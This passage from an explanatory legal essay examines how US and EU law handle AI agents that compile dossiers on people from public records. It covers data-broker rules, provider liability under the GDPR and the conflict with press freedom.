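The Act has a large gap because California's definition of personal information excludes lawfully public facts, such as property records, and people-finder sites rely heavily on those. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general narrowed the gap by concluding that an inference about someone can be personal information even if a company drew it from public facts. On that view, a broker could keep the race result and the planning decision but might have to delete the conclusion that Marta lives at 14 Towpath Lane. The deletion would protect her only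 until somebody spent a few dollars to have an agent draw the conclusion again.

Federal rules focus on foreign buyers. A 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 added Cuba and Venezuela and also covers businesses that aren't brokers, but it applies mostly to bulk data. The threshold is 1,000 devices for precise location data and 10,000 people for health data. Data on government personnel is covered in any amount.

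Unusually, the Justice Department's rule applies even if a seller has removed names or encrypted the data. Its drafters evidently assumed that a foreign intelligence service could still identify the people in it. But the rule exempts public records and widely distributed media, so it doesn't cover a foreign service that uses an agent on the open web, as the Iran-linked operator in Anthropic's report did.

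### The model provider

If a private user falls under the household exemption, the AI company may be the only party the GDPR still binds. Under its preamble, the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for processing personal data, even when the user is exempt. An AI company could argue that the user chose the target and the company only supplied a tool. Google lost with a similar argument in *Google Spain*, where it claimed that it merely indexed what others had published. An agent that writes a dossier gives a far more structured overview than a page of links, so the precedent looks unfavourable to AI companies.

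A remedy is harder to identify. A search engine can remove one link from the results for one name, but an agent can find the same fact in several ways, or infer it. A provider could refuse all questions about anyone who objects, but it would then have to keep a list of people who want privacy, distinguish them from others with the same name, and refuse journalists' questions about objectors who hold public office.

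Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to build face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act has no equivalent ban on written dossiers. In the United States, regulators could treat careless profiling features as an unfair business practice, but no federal statute specifically requires a model to refuse profiling requests.

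### The press, research and open records

A ban on automated collection would be the simplest way to close many of these gaps. Most of the harm from large-scale aggregation depends on automated collection, and people could still look up individual records by hand. But a ban would also hinder reporters, who often need the whole collection, like the journalist looking for favouritism in Ostrey's planning decisions.

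The two legal systems handle this conflict differently. American courts strongly protect people who publish true information. Three months after *Reporters Committee*, the Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper didn't have to pay damages for naming a rape victim, because it had lawfully obtained the name from a police report. In 2011 the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and treated the creation and sharing of information as speech. A broad American ban on dossiers would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge, while a law aimed at threats or fraud would be easier to defend.

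The GDPR requires governments to make exceptions for journalism and research, but courts can still rule against a publisher. Finnish tax records are public. A magazine printed the incomes of 1.2 million people, and a related company offered them by text message. Finnish authorities stopped the mass publication, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision. The court distinguished between giving the public access to records and publishing them in bulk without analysis. This distinction works well for aggregation because it allows a newspaper to investigate a minister's taxes without giving everyone a searchable list of their neighbours' incomes. Judges must still decide how much analysis a database needs to count as journalism.

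The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. This access helps people who study platforms, but an agent testing whether strangers can identify a forum's members would still process those members' personal data.

The law can also restrict registers that were once public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave everyone access to registers of companies' real owners, because it exposed the owners' finances to an unlimited number of people. The Court accepted that the press and anti-corruption groups have a legitimate interest in the data, and a 2024 directive guarantees them access, but by then several countries had already closed their registers to the public. A freelance reporter may now have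 to prove her profession to a foreign registry before she can search. If she must also name the company she wants to see, she can only check companies she already suspects.
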